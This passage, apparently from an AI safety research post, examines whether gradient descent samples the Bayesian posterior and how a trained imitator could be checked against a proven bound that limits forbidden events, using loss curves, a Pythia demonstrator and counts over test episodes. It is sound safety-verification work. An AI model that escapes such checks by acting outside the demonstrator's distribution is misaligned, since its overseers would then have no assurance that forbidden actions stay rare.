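Scherlis and Belrose think it is "likely false" that training a real network samples from the Bayesian posterior, partly because of how training behaves inside a basin. A basin is a region of weight space from which gradient descent leads to the same area of low loss.

In the simplest model, the loss is a quadratic bowl and there is no noise. Along a direction with curvature μ, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by e^(−μt) after time t. Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 2. After a time of 5, a cloud of networks that started round is 148 times as wide in the first direction as in the second. Under the Bayesian posterior, it would be at most 1.41 times as wide. Noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually correct the shape, but real SGD noise is stronger where the loss is steeper. A variant called stochastic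 gradient Langevin dynamics samples the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time.

Scherlis and Belrose favor a weaker hypothesis, under which training reaches each basin's low-loss area with a probability proportional to the basin's prior mass. The distribution within a basin can then take any shape. They also consider a version for two low-loss regions A and B:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = ln( Prior(A) / Prior(B) ) + ln( density ratio ).

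Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, and the density ratio measures how much training favors points in A over points in B. The hypothesis is that the prior-mass term stays larger than the density term, which would still allow large departures from Bayes. If A had e^1000 times the prior mass of B but training favored points in B by a factor of e^900, training would be e^100 times as likely to end in A as in B, instead of e^1000 times.

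A region's mass may come from many separate pieces. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that individual minima can be small if enough of them have similar test loss. The optimizer may also matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions, which would explain why these methods often generalize worse than plain SGD.

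They also propose a direct test. If researchers could measure the prior mass of all the starting weights that training turns into a given behavior, they would know the probability that training produces that behavior, and could compare that probability with the behavior's own prior mass.

### What a trained imitator would have to satisfy

The neighborhood bound extends to a trained imitator only if there is a proven limit on the imitator's expected approximation gap over the whole horizon. Proving that gradient descent samples from the posterior would not be enough, because a single draw can have far higher log loss than the mixture. The proof would also have to show that most posterior draws predict the demonstrator well in KL divergence. The hypothesis about basins would need a further result about the networks that training reaches inside each basin.

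Measuring the loss can replace part of this proof. When a network trains on each piece of data only once, the area under its loss curve is its total loss, whether or not the network is Bayesian. If this total is below a proven bound on the mixture's loss, the network has met the bound on that data. If the total is above the bound, the excess is a lower limit on the approximation gap.

The bound can be tested most precisely when the demonstrator is a network, because its probabilities are known and the regret can be calculated exactly. With Pythia 31M as the demonstrator, the local-volume estimate at a radius of 0.01 nats implies a bound of about 1.7 billion nats over 83 billion tokens. An engineer could train a new network of the same design on that much text generated by Pythia and check whether its regret stays below the bound.

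For a human demonstrator, an uncertainty of 0.1 nats per token in the entropy of human text adds up to 1,000 nats over a 10,000-token episode. A 1% limit on forbidden events requires a divergence of about 0.01 nats per episode, so measured loss can't confirm that the divergence is small enough. Counting forbidden events directly is easier. If the imitator acts in 300 independent test episodes and none contains a forbidden event, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% in episodes of the same kind.
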